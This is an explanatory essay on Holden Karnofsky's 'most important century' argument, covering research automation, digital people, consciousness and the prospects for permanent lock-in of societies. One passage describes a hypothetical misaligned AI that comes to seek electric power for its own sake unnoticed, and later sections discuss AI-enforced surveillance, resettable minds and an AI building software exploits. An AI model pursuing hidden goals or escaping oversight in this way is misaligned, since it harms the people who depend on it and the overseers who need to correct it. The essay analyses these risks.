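# Holden Karnofsky on digital people, lock-in and the most important century

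## The most important century and the idea of digital people

"The most important century" is a series of posts Holden Karnofsky published in 2021 on his blog, Cold Takes. He argues that the 21st century could matter more than any other in human history, because AI that can do scientific research might, within years, bring about a future that most people think is thousands of years away. "Digital people", human minds running as software, are his main example of how strange that future could be.

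Karnofsky worked in charity before he turned to AI. He co-founded GiveWell, which looks for global health charities backed by good evidence, and then the foundation Open Philanthropy, one of the largest funders of work on AI risk according to Harvard's profile page *Holden Karnofsky*. He sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021. In January 2025 he joined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* that he works there on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's protocols for managing the risks of its powerful models.

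Karnofsky has a conflict of interest because his wife co-founded Anthropic and is its president. *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) put her stake at about $14.2 billion at the last private share price, including some 264,500 options and stock units that belong to Karnofsky. That was in October, before the company's stock market listing. He has told readers to weigh the conflict for themselves, adding that almost all the policies he advocates would lower the value of the shares if they had any effect. The tie is as old as the series. In Cold Takes' *The "most important century" blog post series*, he thanks his wife for reading the earliest drafts and names her brother Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as one of three people from whom much of his thinking comes. The conflict has little bearing on whether a computer could simulate a mind,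 but readers should be warier of what he says about how much AI companies matter and how they ought to behave.

### The chain of claims

Karnofsky's argument begins with PASTA, short for "process for automating scientific and technological advancement". *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* defines it as AI, whether one system or many together, that can do essentially everything humans now do to speed up science and technology. Karnofsky prefers the term to "artificial general intelligence" because his argument requires only AI that can do research, not AI that matches people at everything. He expects PASTA to come from ordinary machine learning. Developers might train some AIs to write papers or design experiments, others to judge whether a paper is original or contains errors, and "manager" AIs to assign the work, until the systems together can do every step that used to require a person.

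PASTA matters so much because of a feedback loop. For most of history, as Karnofsky reads it, more food meant more people, more people had more ideas, and the ideas produced more food. In one of his diagrams, eight people have one idea each, every idea raises the harvest by half, and the food supply grows from 8 units to 8 × 1.5⁸, or about 205, which feeds 205 people with 205 ideas. The loop broke a couple of hundred years ago, when population growth levelled off and extra resources made people richer instead of more numerous.

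In an early post in the series, Karnofsky imagines the Duplicator, a machine that instantly clones people. He argues that copying minds would restore the loop, and that a world economy that now doubles every few decades could then double every year or even every month until it hit physical limits. PASTA would do the Duplicator's job in software. More resources would buy more AIs, which would have more ideas, including ideas for building better and cheaper AIs. He notes that in standard growth models, productivity goes to infinity this century once a technology fully automates innovation, though the infinity is best read as the point where the model stops applying. This result depends on full automation, since any step that still needs a human would limit the pace. Karnofsky acknowledges this as a weak point in the series, and wrote a separate post on how complete the automation has to be.

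The chain ends in a world that humans as we know them no longer run. PASTA could speed up research enough to produce digital people. It could also be misaligned, pursuing aims its makers did not intend. Karnofsky gives the example of a system that gets a positive training signal whenever its work happens to give it control of more electric power. The system ends up seeking electric power for its own sake, and nobody notices until it is very capable. He also allows for "something else" besides digital people and misaligned AI.

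In the roadmap that opens Cold Takes' *The Most Important Century*, he gives the title phrase two meanings:

- During this century we develop technologies that end the period in which humans as we know them are the main force in world events. This is therefore our last chance to shape how that transition happens.
- Whatever the main force then is goes on to create highly stable civilizations that fill the galaxy for billions of years, and this century's transition could shape all of that.

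The galactic claim requires much more. This century could be humans' last chance to influence the handover of their leading role even if whatever replaced them kept changing forever. But its effects would extend over billions of years only if the resulting civilization lasted.

Both claims sound grandiose, which Karnofsky says kept him sceptical for years. He answers that the tamer views are strange too. Even if settlement of the galaxy starts 100,000 years from now, that date is less than a pixel from his own on a timeline of the galaxy's history, and people alive today still live in the brief period when a nearly lifeless galaxy fills up. This is a good defence of the claim that we live in a special era, but it gives no reason to prefer this century to the next thousand centuries. Economic history narrows the period a little. Growth of a few percent a year cannot continue for even 10,000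 more years, because the galaxy does not have enough atoms to support it, so the last few generations are unusual whatever comes next. But to single out this century, he still needs to estimate when PASTA will arrive.

### The 2021 forecast and what has happened since

In 2021 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He relied mainly on a method called "biological anchors", which compares the computing power that AI developers can afford with estimates of what the human brain, or evolution as a whole, has used. He also warned that there was no field of experts who could confirm or contradict the numbers.

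AI has progressed faster than Karnofsky forecast. OpenAI reported in "Research acceleration: The jagged frontier" (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The AI Futures Project wrote in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" (November 2026) that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *AI #193* that Anthropic had amended its share prospectus to warn that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. That definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Karnofsky works on.

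These measures cover only AI research, which is one part of what PASTA would automate, but it is the part that would let AI speed up its own improvement. The results are also uneven. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs but at 25% of tasks in writing the code that serves models to users. Full automation has not arrived, but 2060 now looks like far too late a date for even odds of it.

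### What digital people could do

A digital person, in the simplest case, is a computer simulation of a specific human being who lives in a virtual environment that simulates sights, sounds and even hunger. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* introduces the idea through the American footballer Jerry Rice, whose double in a 1997 video game ran, jumped and dropped the ball roughly as the real man did. If the designers kept improving the double until he gave interviews, joked with his virtual children and filed his virtual taxes exactly as Rice would, the double would be a digital person. Mind uploading, which means scanning a brain and simulating it, is the easiest route to picture. Karnofsky also counts digital descendants of humanity who are not copies of anyone in particular, provided they have moral worth and are at least as capable as humans.

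The consequences of digital people come mostly from two ordinary properties of software: anyone can copy it, and it runs as fast as the hardware allows. In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky imagines digital people thinking perhaps thousands or millions of times faster than we do. A digital person stuck on a problem could make hundreds of copies of herself, have each try a different approach, and then make many copies of the one who succeeded. Temporary copies could finish a task and then retire to a pleasant virtual life at very low speed, which takes little computing power. That prospect might make people more willing to copy themselves. Teams could speed up or slow down so that every piece of a large project was ready on the same day.

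Karnofsky's example for social science is meditation. Researchers today can test whether it helps by comparing meditators with everyone else, but the two groups differ in many other ways. They can also assign people to meditate at random, but this is slow and expensive and tends to give unclear results. A digital person could make a copy, let the copy meditate for several years at high speed, and see how it turned out. The copy shares the original's entire past, so the comparison is far cleaner than any available now. One pair would not be enough, since two copies could diverge by chance, but a few dozen copies would give much stronger evidence. The method also creates people in order to experiment on them, and Karnofsky says that without firm protection of informed consent it would allow an enormous amount of abuse.

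Control of the environment could also help or harm digital people. Designers could build a world without hunger or cancer, in which no signal corresponding to a punch ever reached anyone. But whoever ran the server could have almost unlimited power over the people on it. Karnofsky imagines a rule that lets server owners run whatever they like, including copies of anyone. Owners could then force copies to work, or publish them for others to abuse. The same control could make a society of digital people permanent, whether that society was good or bad.

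Digital people could live anywhere a computer can run. The raw materials, energy and room for computers are abundant throughout the galaxy, so the number of digital people could become enormous.

Much of this comes from *The Age of Em*, a book in which the economist Robin Hanson tries to predict in detail how a society of uploaded minds would work. Karnofsky borrows the range of speeds, the retirement of temporary copies and the well-timed teams, but not the forecast. He finds the book too specific in many places and doubts that the world it describes would have much in common with a real world of digital people.

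The details of the technology matter little to Karnofsky's argument, because he thinks any technology would have similar consequences if it allowed both extreme control over our experiences and surroundings and the duplication of human minds. Uploading is the version that is easiest to imagine, so the argument would survive proof that brain scanning will never work. But one of the two properties could arrive without the other, and on his account this would probably happen for a time. PASTA comes first, and it supplies researchers that anyone can copy and speed up, so the explosion in growth does not need digital people. Digital people would add beings for whom the future could be good or bad.

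### Whether they would be conscious

Karnofsky believes that a detailed and accurate enough simulation of a human would be conscious to the same degree as a human, and for the same reasons. If a digital person put a virtual hand on a virtual stove, cried out and pulled it away, he thinks they would feel pain. He gives two thought experiments to support this view.

In one thought experiment, someone replaces a single neuron in his brain with an electronic device that receives and sends the same signals. He behaves as before and notices nothing. The replacement continues, neuron by neuron, until all of them have been replaced. If his experience had dimmed along the way, he could have noticed and said so, but his behaviour cannot have changed, because every input and output stayed the same. If the network is then taken out of his head and fed signals directly, it is a simulation running on a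 computer. This is a version of the philosopher David Chalmers's "fading qualia" argument (qualia are the felt qualities of experience). The argument makes it seem bizarre that consciousness could slip away unnoticed, though it does not strictly rule this out.

In the other thought experiment, Karnofsky imagines asking his digital copy whether it is conscious. The copy insists that it is, even after seeing proof that it is virtual. If a mind that reasons just as his does reaches that conclusion from the same facts, what grounds would he have for calling it wrong?

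*Digital people*, from the newsletter Experience Machines, responds by drawing on the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. He thinks the neuron swap is impossible because neurons do more than switch on and off. They also take part in the diffusion of small molecules, respond to blood flow and change with the activity of their own genes. Silicon parts that left all this out would alter what the brain does, so behaviour would drift as the replacement went on, whereas the argument assumes that behaviour stays the same. Godfrey-Smith does not claim that living tissue has some magic ingredient. He allows that a material that did all the same things might well support a mind, but he thinks the usual candidates would not do the same things.

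This badly damages the neuron argument, but it does less damage to the idea of digital people, because a simulation need not replace parts one for one. As the newsletter points out, a computer could also model the molecules and the blood flow, at whatever level of detail matters, and the conversation with the copy would then proceed as before. The copy would say he was conscious, and he would have the same reasons as Karnofsky for saying so. A sceptic can still reply that an accurate copy would say this whether or not it was conscious. That is true, but the sceptic must then explain why the same words are stronger evidence of consciousness when a brain produces them.

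Simulating a brain in more detail takes more computing power. The FAQ's best guess is that reproducing what a brain does takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, about ten times what a $10,000 computer could do in 2021. Its high-end estimate is ten million times larger, and that much computing power would have cost about $1 trillion. If Godfrey-Smith is right about how much of the biology matters, conscious simulations would probably fall toward the high end. The newsletter's author concludes that AIs advanced enough to make such simulations possible would also do most jobs more cheaply, so few people would build human-like minds for their work. Karnofsky partly allows for this. He thinks it reasonably likely that digital people would be quite unlike today's humans, and he mentions a possible future in which capable but unconscious AIs exist alongside conscious beings with few skills.

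If Karnofsky is wrong that digital people would be conscious, the moral stakes are much lower, because a galaxy of simulated lives that nobody experiences would contain no joy or suffering. Some stakes would remain for biological humans, who would still have to live in whatever world the digital population made. Digital people would be just as productive, and studying them would still teach us about human behaviour. Stability does not require consciousness either. Digital people who felt nothing would still believe they had feelings, as we do, and would still hold the values of the people they were copied from. They could still spread through space and set up communities designed to keep those values in place.

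## How a society of digital people could be made permanent

Many emperors and dictators had enormous power and would have liked to keep their societies unchanged forever, but none managed it. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Karnofsky asks what stopped them, and whether it would also stop someone who ruled over digital people. He uses "lock-in" for a state in which key facts about a society, such as who rules or which ideology dominates, stay fixed indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years. He calls the opposite "dynamism", where such facts keep changing over decades, centuries or millennia.

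Karnofsky thinks technology could greatly weaken five things that have kept societies changing: aging and death, population turnover, chaos, natural events and the search for improvement. Competition between societies also causes change, but he is much less sure that technology would end it.

### Five sources of change

It is hard to keep a society the same for thousands of years partly because its rulers die. They can hand power to their children or allies, but a lot changes with each handover. Digital people need not age or die, and advanced medicine might end aging for biological humans too. It is unclear how much difference this would make. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg,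 which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without aging. If Sandberg is right, dictators usually lose power for other reasons before they reach old age, and immortality alone would not help them much.

Ordinary people also die, and the generation that replaces them has different values, which Karnofsky considers quite a big driver of change. A digital population could grow so fast that it soon filled whatever space and computing power it had. If nobody died after that, there would be no room for a new generation. Rulers could also choose what new people were like. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably support their leader because someone would have designed them to, so the regime would not need to spy on them.

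Karnofsky uses "chaos" to mean that no government has ever been able to watch and control everything in its territory. Whoever controls the server running a virtual environment can do that, and powerful people could make copies of themselves to act as inspectors and police. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. This would remove a common cause of revolutions. Many governments have fallen because their own soldiers joined a coup or let it happen.

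Droughts, changes in climate and shortages have also disrupted human societies, but digital people need little besides energy and working computers. Even the worst natural disasters would probably not destroy them. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a large asteroid or a supervolcano threatens the whole world mainly because the dust could block the sun for years, killing plants and the animals that depend on them. A civilization of machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy.

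The search for improvement differs from the other points because it concerns what governments want. Most governments today do not want to stop society from changing, and elected officials generally see their job as making people's lives better. Karnofsky expects the rate of improvement to trail off eventually, once technology has given people most of what it can. With less to gain from change, a government might then decide to keep society as it is. This is the weakest of the five points, because people who had run out of useful inventions could still disagree about how to live and might want the freedom to change their minds.

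### The community that resets itself

In his post on digital people, Karnofsky gives an example of how a ruler could make such a society permanent. A community of digital people forms its own government, either by overpowering the existing government or with its consent. The new government turns authoritarian and repeals basic human rights protections. Its leader wants to stay in power forever, or at least to keep a favoured ideology in power.

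The head then gets the virtual environment's source code and rewrites it, or uses robots to alter the server physically. From then on, the software blocks any action that would change who is in power. If a change is about to happen anyway, the software returns the environment to an earlier state. It could also reset the people, erasing their memory of what they had tried to do.

Someone outside could still hack or destroy the server. But if the community did this after a long period of population growth and space settlement, the server might be light-years from anyone who cared to interfere.

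The difficult part of this design is deciding what should trigger a reset. Software can easily check who holds an office, but it is much harder to check whether that person still governs, or whether an official ideology still means what it used to. Ministers could gradually take over behind a figurehead without triggering a reset. The ruler could make the trigger more sensitive, but the software would then reset the community more often, and every full reset would erase whatever people had learned or built since the last saved state. A ruler who wanted both progress and permanence would need something intelligent to watch over the society and judge which changes to allow.

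Karnofsky finds the prospect of lock-in disturbing, though he thinks it could also do good, such as by ensuring that no dictator ever gained power or that certain human rights were always protected. He thinks the civilization should first become "mature", by which he means fair, prosperous and committed to freedom and self-determination, with its whole population thriving. He warns that hasty lock-in could leave a huge population of conscious people in a dysfunctional or dystopian world.

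But a society's rulers would probably decide when it was mature, and a self-satisfied government could easily think it had reached that point. Even well-meaning people could make their own mistakes permanent. MacAskill takes up Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, a society that stops generational change to protect its good values may lose the means of finding better ones. Finnveden and colleagues suggest a more modest kind of lock-in, in which an institution resists every source of change except a few that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. This would keep out dictators while letting citizens correct their society's errors.

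### Digital error correction

Over billions of years, even very rare faults will happen many times, so the program that prevents change would itself need protection from change. Digital error correction can provide this by keeping several copies of any important information, comparing them regularly, and restoring any copy that differs from the majority. Karnofsky cites *Value lock-in notes* (2021), informal notes that the physicist Jess Riedel made while working at Open Philanthropy, for the claim that error correction could make a society extremely stable.

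A small calculation shows why the method is so powerful. The numbers are only an illustration, and Karnofsky does not use them. Suppose there are three copies of one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, and each copy has a 0.1% chance of going wrong in a given interval. At the end of the interval a computer takes a majority vote. The vote gives the wrong answer only if at least two copies have failed, and the chance of that is

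3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003,

or about 3 in a million. A single copy would fail 1 time in 1,000. With five copies, three would have to fail together, and the chance drops to about 1 in 100 million.

The calculation assumes that a fault in one copy does not make a fault in another more likely. The vote fails if an earthquake destroys all three copies or a hacker alters all three. The calculation also assumes that the computer repairs faulty copies after every interval. Without repairs, each copy would have an even chance of being faulty after about 700 intervals, and a majority of three would then be no more reliable than a single copy.

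In an online discussion of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden worked through a more realistic case, using an error rate for ordinary computer memory and a daily vote among the copies. He found that one unprotected bit has only about a 0.4% chance of surviving a billion years unchanged. With three copies, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) would still pick up around a million errors. With five, the whole petabyte would have about a 99.99% chance of surviving intact.

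To guard against accidents such as earthquakes, Finnveden would store all this at five different sites, which brings the total to 25 times the original storage. One reader asked whether a civilization that spent 96% of its storage on spare copies could keep up with its rivals. Finnveden replied that protecting every bit this way would take a lot of storage, but protecting a few crucial files, such as the minds of a few decision-makers, would take little. His scheme also needs a functioning civilization to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware.

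This is a strong case that information can last, but a society is more than stored information. Error correction ensures that a computer runs a program exactly as written, but a mind that is running perfectly can still hear a new argument and change its views. A ruler who wants a mind to keep thinking and learning without ever changing its loyalties has to solve a different and harder problem.

### Why lock-in might go only one way

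Karnofsky argues that, over a long enough period, open societies should tend to end up locked in, even though a government able to lock in its society might choose not to. A society that stays open can still be locked in later, and even a few years under a government that wants lock-in could be enough to make it last indefinitely.

He gives no figures, so these numbers are again only an illustration. Suppose an open society has a constant 0.1% chance of locking itself in during any given century, and can never reopen once it has. The chance of lock-in after *n* centuries is then 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 10% after 100 centuries, 63% after 1,000 and more than 99% after 5,000. Digital people who ran a thousand times faster than humans would live through a thousand centuries in a single calendar century. Karnofsky similarly says that a lot of "time" could go by before this century ends.

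The result depends on the chance of lock-in staying the same each century. If people in the open society learned to guard against lock-in and halved the chance every century, the total risk over all future time would be only about 0.2%. The total stays low only if the chance falls fast enough, but the argument doesn't rule that out.

Finnveden and colleagues reply that a society that has made many kinds of lock-in permanently very unlikely has already stabilized something about itself. They are right, but this makes the conclusion much less frightening. The argument shows that a society will eventually fix some of its features, and the feature it fixes could be its own openness, for example through a constitution that does nothing except prevent permanent rule.

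The argument also depends on lock-in being irreversible. If locked-in societies reopened at the same rate of 0.1% per century, a society would spend about half its time locked in over the long run.

Lock-in could nevertheless happen gradually, and the point of no return could come long before anyone had the technology for permanent rule, provided that the technology of control kept improving. MacAskill (2025), in *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government first secure their power for ten years, then use that time to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure another forty. Each method only has to last until they have a better one. But their odds of success have to improve as they go. If every extension had a 90% chance of success, the leaders would be more likely than not to lose power somewhere in the first seven.

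### Lock-in without digital people

Karnofsky said in his original post that he knew of few in-depth analyses of lock-in, and he later called his own discussion "pretty hand-wavy". *AGI and Lock-in* provides much of the missing analysis, but it is not an independent check on his view. Parts of it began as an unfinished report that Riedel wrote at Karnofsky's foundation, and Finnveden was working there when the paper came out.

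The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. Finnveden and colleagues expect AGI to arrive before anyone can simulate a human brain, and their argument does not depend on digital people. This makes the case for lock-in much stronger, because doubts about uploading or consciousness do not affect it. The argument also does not require superintelligence, since AI at about the human level would be enough.

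The paper's main claim has three parts, which concern preserving values, carrying them out and preventing disruption. To preserve values, an institution would need a record detailed enough to settle cases that its founders never thought of. Written records do this poorly, because nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible, for example, what they would have thought about a dilemma created by a new technology. But an institution could store and consult an entire mind, such as a simulated human or an AI that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. Error correction would keep the stored mind intact.

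Carrying out those values is harder, because the AIs that do the institution's daily work have to keep learning, and what they learn might change their goals. Finnveden and colleagues propose starting a fresh copy of the original mind whenever an important decision comes up. The copy would have had no time to drift, and would learn only what it needed to judge the case. Several copies could hear the evidence in different orders and then compare their conclusions. Other AIs could be supervised, tested and frequently reset. As a last resort, a very cautious institution could ban any line of thought that might change its values, which could end progress in philosophy. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that treating human minds this way would be a serious wrong, and that AIs might also be able to suffer harm from it, but they also want to know what an unscrupulous institution could do.

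Tomasik, in *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, is more doubtful. He agrees that agents with goals have a strong reason to preserve them, but he thinks this would be very difficult in complicated systems, especially chaotic ones. The fresh copies partly address this difficulty by giving the institution a fixed standard to return to. But someone still has to explain a changed world to them, and the explanation can influence their verdict. An institution that gave up growth and research would have far less to explain, so permanence is easiest for a society willing to stagnate.

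The institution would use loyal AIs for every task it depended on, so that nobody could bring it down by refusing to work. It could also assign an AI to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight computer chips that together probably matched or exceeded the processing power of a human brain, and Finnveden and colleagues expect the price to fall a lot. They doubt that so much surveillance would be necessary, because the institution might only have to stop people from acquiring extremely destructive weapons or escaping into space to build a rival civilization. They are most uncertain about computer security, since a single hack might do more damage when so much power is in one place.

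Finnveden and colleagues call their arguments about preserving values and preventing disruption "solid", but are less certain about putting those values into practice. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but they cannot identify and rule out every possible source of drift. They are especially confident that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because it could stop changing altogether. They think it more likely than not that a society could last a trillion years if it never met aliens, and they put the chance that this is possible at 20% or more.

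The authors estimate what is feasible but do not argue that lock-in is likely. They acknowledge that almost nobody may want to build an institution they could not later change, and that most people might come to similar views after enough thought, in which case early choices would matter less. When they argue that an institution could resist disruption, they assume it already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They think a world government is a real possibility but do not try to show that one will arise.

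## Whether rivalry or other forces would keep societies changing

In November 2021, Karnofsky named his treatment of lock-in as one of the two weakest points in his series, calling it "hand-wavy". The economist Robin Hanson, whose book Karnofsky had drawn on for digital people, had already criticised this part of the series on his blog, Overcoming Bias. In Karnofsky's summary, Hanson objects that a government could have complete control at home and still face attack from outside.

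New technology does not obviously remove this source of change. Governments of digital people could attack one another, and would negotiate under that threat. A ruler who had frozen a society might have to let it change again to match a neighbour's weapons. Rivalry can also force change without war. Karnofsky reads Hanson as expecting the population to grow until its members must work almost all the time to survive. A society that had locked in leisure would then fall behind its neighbours. Hanson told The Not Unreasonable Podcast that competition might become limited in some ways but would mostly remain strong, and that few assumptions are as reliable as this one for predicting strange worlds.

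In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi gives an example from prehistory. Early farmers were hungrier and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers tended to win when the two groups fought over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die. Nobody chose this for humanity, and most people at the time would probably have rejected it. Assadi calls a future shaped by competition in this way an "evolutionary future".

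### How rivalry might end

Karnofsky has three replies to Hanson. One party might gain such a lead that it took control of the whole Earth. The major powers might agree to divide up the galaxy and leave each other alone. Or settlements in space might turn out to be much easier to defend than to attack. Weaker forms of these outcomes could also combine, for example if attacks were possible but would bring such heavy losses that nobody risked a war.

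These are almost the same as the three conditions that Assadi thinks could prevent an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between powers, or a strong advantage for defence. Suppose competition decides the future whenever all three are missing. If, purely for illustration, each has an even chance of existing when the others do not, competition has at least a 12.5% chance of deciding the future. To get that minimum below 1%, each condition would need a chance of about 78%. Karnofsky is in a fairly good position because he needs only one of his replies to be right, but each requires a lot to be true.

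An agreement to divide the galaxy would have to last as long as the lock-in it protected, with no court or police force to enforce it. Assadi describes two countries that agree the stronger one would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could split the disputed resources 60–40 and avoid fighting. But the stronger country could then use its larger share to demand more, and it can't convincingly promise not to.

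Future powers might solve this with "treaty bots", robots that both sides build together to enforce the deal. But each side would have to trust the other's code. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear inspection software that would look honest to expert judges but secretly cheat. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real weapon, so a country could take credit for dismantling warheads that had never existed. Advanced AIs might find it easier to prove their intentions to one another, but if they resemble today's neural networks, inspecting their code may reveal little more about their intentions than inspecting our brains reveals about ours.

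Societies with strong enough defences would not need an agreement to keep rivalry from changing them. Some hunter-gatherers on the Andaman Islands kept their way of life because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Distance might protect settlements in space in the same way, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach. But the islanders were safe only until ships improved, and nobody knows whether the most advanced technology will make defence easier than attack.

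Digital people would also have to worry about hackers. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes a test in which the AI model GLM 5.3 built working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes for the Firefox browser that developers had published but not yet shipped. This is weak evidence about technology millions of years from now, but it is a reason not to assume that distance alone would keep a server safe.

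Karnofsky adds that there are no signs of intelligent life beyond Earth, so a power that controlled this planet might never meet an attacker. Hanson's research suggests that it eventually would. In "An Alien War Nightmare", a 2022 post reprinted in *Our Future*, he estimates that if our descendants spread through space, they will meet other expanding civilizations in roughly a billion years. If defence had only a modest advantage, a civilization that could move its forces at about 2% of the speed of light might eventually take all of a neighbour's territory. Fear of this could lead a civilization to keep a strong central government, able to tax its people heavily and arm its borders, long before it met anyone. In that case the prospect of a rival would encourage one kind of lock-in. Even if contact eventually ended the lock-in, a billion years of unchanging rule would be long enough to justify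 most of the fears about it.

### Whether a lead of months would be enough

Only one of Karnofsky's replies, that one party could take control, can be tested to any great extent with current evidence. He argues that developing PASTA a few months before anyone else could amount to a lead of several centuries in science and technology. He reasoned similarly about safety research in July 2025, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, suggesting that AIs at roughly the human level could do "millions of person-years" of research within months. Four million people working full time would take three months to do one million person-years of research.

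A million person-years of work would produce less than a million years of progress, because some steps, such as experiments in the physical world, cannot be hurried. In the 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, Karnofsky called such bottlenecks the best objection to his whole argument. He thinks so many artificial researchers would probably find ways around most of them, for example by simulating many of the experiments.

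How much advantage a lead of a few months gives depends on the speed of progress. If two rivals improve at the same rate and one is always four months behind, the leader is about 1.3 times as capable when capabilities double every year, and 16 times as capable when they double every month. So an ordinary lead could become overwhelming during an explosion in capabilities, even if it stayed four months long. The follower would catch up after the leader reached the limits of what technology can do, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

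Recent leads have lasted months. One way to measure them is to compare closed models, which only their developers can run, with open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. In October it put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so these figures also give a rough estimate of the American lead over China. They exclude any stronger models that companies have not released.

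The gap between the leading companies is probably smaller still. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that if Anthropic dropped out of the race, its rivals would be delighted and take the investment and much of the talent. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the field, he would expect progress to slow only slightly. Such a small slowdown would be surprising if any one company were far ahead.

A large technological lead would not necessarily give a country control of the world. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1% of the world economy to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to something like 95%. That estimate is too high, because a country that starts at 15% and outgrows the rest of the world by the same factor as Britain did would end up with about 75%. Even a country with 95% of the world economy might not be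 able to control rivals that have nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its bombs and artillery give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

Karnofsky could therefore be right about a short lead, but today's gaps alone would not be enough. Progress would have to become many times faster, rivals would have to fail to steal or copy the leader's work, and the leader would have to be willing to disarm everyone else while it could. If progress exploded in several countries within weeks of each other, the balance of power might hardly change.

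### The three long-run futures

Even if rivalry continued, it might not keep societies open. Karnofsky divides the possibilities into three:

- In "full discretionary lock-in", a government or coalition fixes whatever features of its society it chooses, indefinitely.
- In "predictable competitive dynamics", military rivalry goes on, and the most productive and aggressive digital beings come to fill most of the galaxy. They may do little except strive for resources.
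- In "true dynamism", events stay free and unpredictable, perhaps because people have deliberately put measures in place to prevent the other two outcomes.

Hanson's objection is only partly reassuring, because rivals may bring down every would-be eternal ruler and still leave a world whose main features never change. In recent centuries technology has moved so fast that no way of organising society has had time to win everywhere before conditions changed. If technology stopped advancing, Assadi points out, the same practices could go on winning forever. Competition could also change what digital minds want, by favouring those who focus better or love their work more. In an extreme case that Assadi takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, digital minds might even stop being conscious if consciousness did not help them compete.

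Karnofsky then argues that choosing among these futures could itself make this century the most important one. Suppose all three are equally likely today and we end up with true dynamism. Later centuries might be full of enormously interesting and consequential events, but none would matter as much as the decision that kept the future open.

The thesis is almost impossible to disprove, because the three categories cover almost everything that could happen and each would count in its favour. But it could still fail, since it requires this century to settle which future we get. If all three futures are still possible in 2100, the decisive century is still to come. And if competition is as hard to stop as Hanson believes, this century decides very little, because we would get the competitive future whatever anyone did now.

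An open future raises another problem for Karnofsky, because he also argues that a society without lock-in keeps getting new chances to adopt it. If he is right, reaching true dynamism this century would only postpone the decision, unless people also made that openness very hard to undo.

He came close to this idea in his 2023 interview with the Dwarkesh Podcast, where he said it might be worth locking in some things to prevent worse kinds of lock-in. His example was a permanent rule that no single person may hold all the power.

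In the same interview, Karnofsky said that if transformative AI arrives, the chance of lock-in is perhaps "a quarter, a third, a half", though he added that he was making up numbers. Multiplying this by his 2021 estimate of a two-thirds chance of transformative AI by 2100 gives a chance of roughly 17% to 33% for lock-in through AI developed this century. On these figures, lock-in is likely enough to take seriously but less likely than not.

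### What remains without it

Karnofsky thinks most of his argument would still hold in spirit if lock-in is impossible, because this century could still be humans' last chance to shape how they hand over their leading role. He cares more about drawing attention to a badly neglected issue than about whether this is literally the most important century, so he considers lock-in a less serious weak point than whether AI would change the world so fast.

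Karnofsky is right that people who expect to hand over control of the world within decades have strong reason to prepare, even if the results last only a few thousand years. But his claim that this could be the most important century in all of history is harder to defend if nothing is permanent. The effects of a good or bad transition could fade as later societies changed, and some later century might matter just as much. The main exception is human extinction, which would be permanent even without technology for controlling societies.

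Critics within effective altruism, the movement that tries to do as much good as possible and in which the series became standard reading, have called this flexibility a fault. One objection is that Karnofsky never defines "important" precisely enough to compare two centuries, so readers can agree with the slogan while meaning different things by it. His defenders answer that he was writing accessible blog posts, not a philosophy paper. A better reply is to drop the slogan and ask separately whether AI will automate research this century, whether humans will lose their leading role as a result, and whether anything about the new world will be permanent. These questions are clear enough to argue about, and someone can answer yes to the first two and no to the third.

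Other complaints are about the evidence. A civilization that lasted a billion years would contain ten million centuries, so the chance that any particular one is the most important looks like 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky has put this century's chance at 15–30%. To get from 1 in 10 million to 20%, he needs evidence about 2.5 million times more likely if the thesis is true than if it is false. His remarks about how strange our era is do not obviously provide such evidence.

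But this starting point is too low. It treats the decisive century as equally likely to fall anywhere in a billion years. A civilization can automate research for the first time only once, and if it ever does, it will probably do so fairly soon after inventing computers, which leaves far fewer plausible centuries. This argument does not show that the results would last, so the critics are right to demand separate evidence for lock-in.

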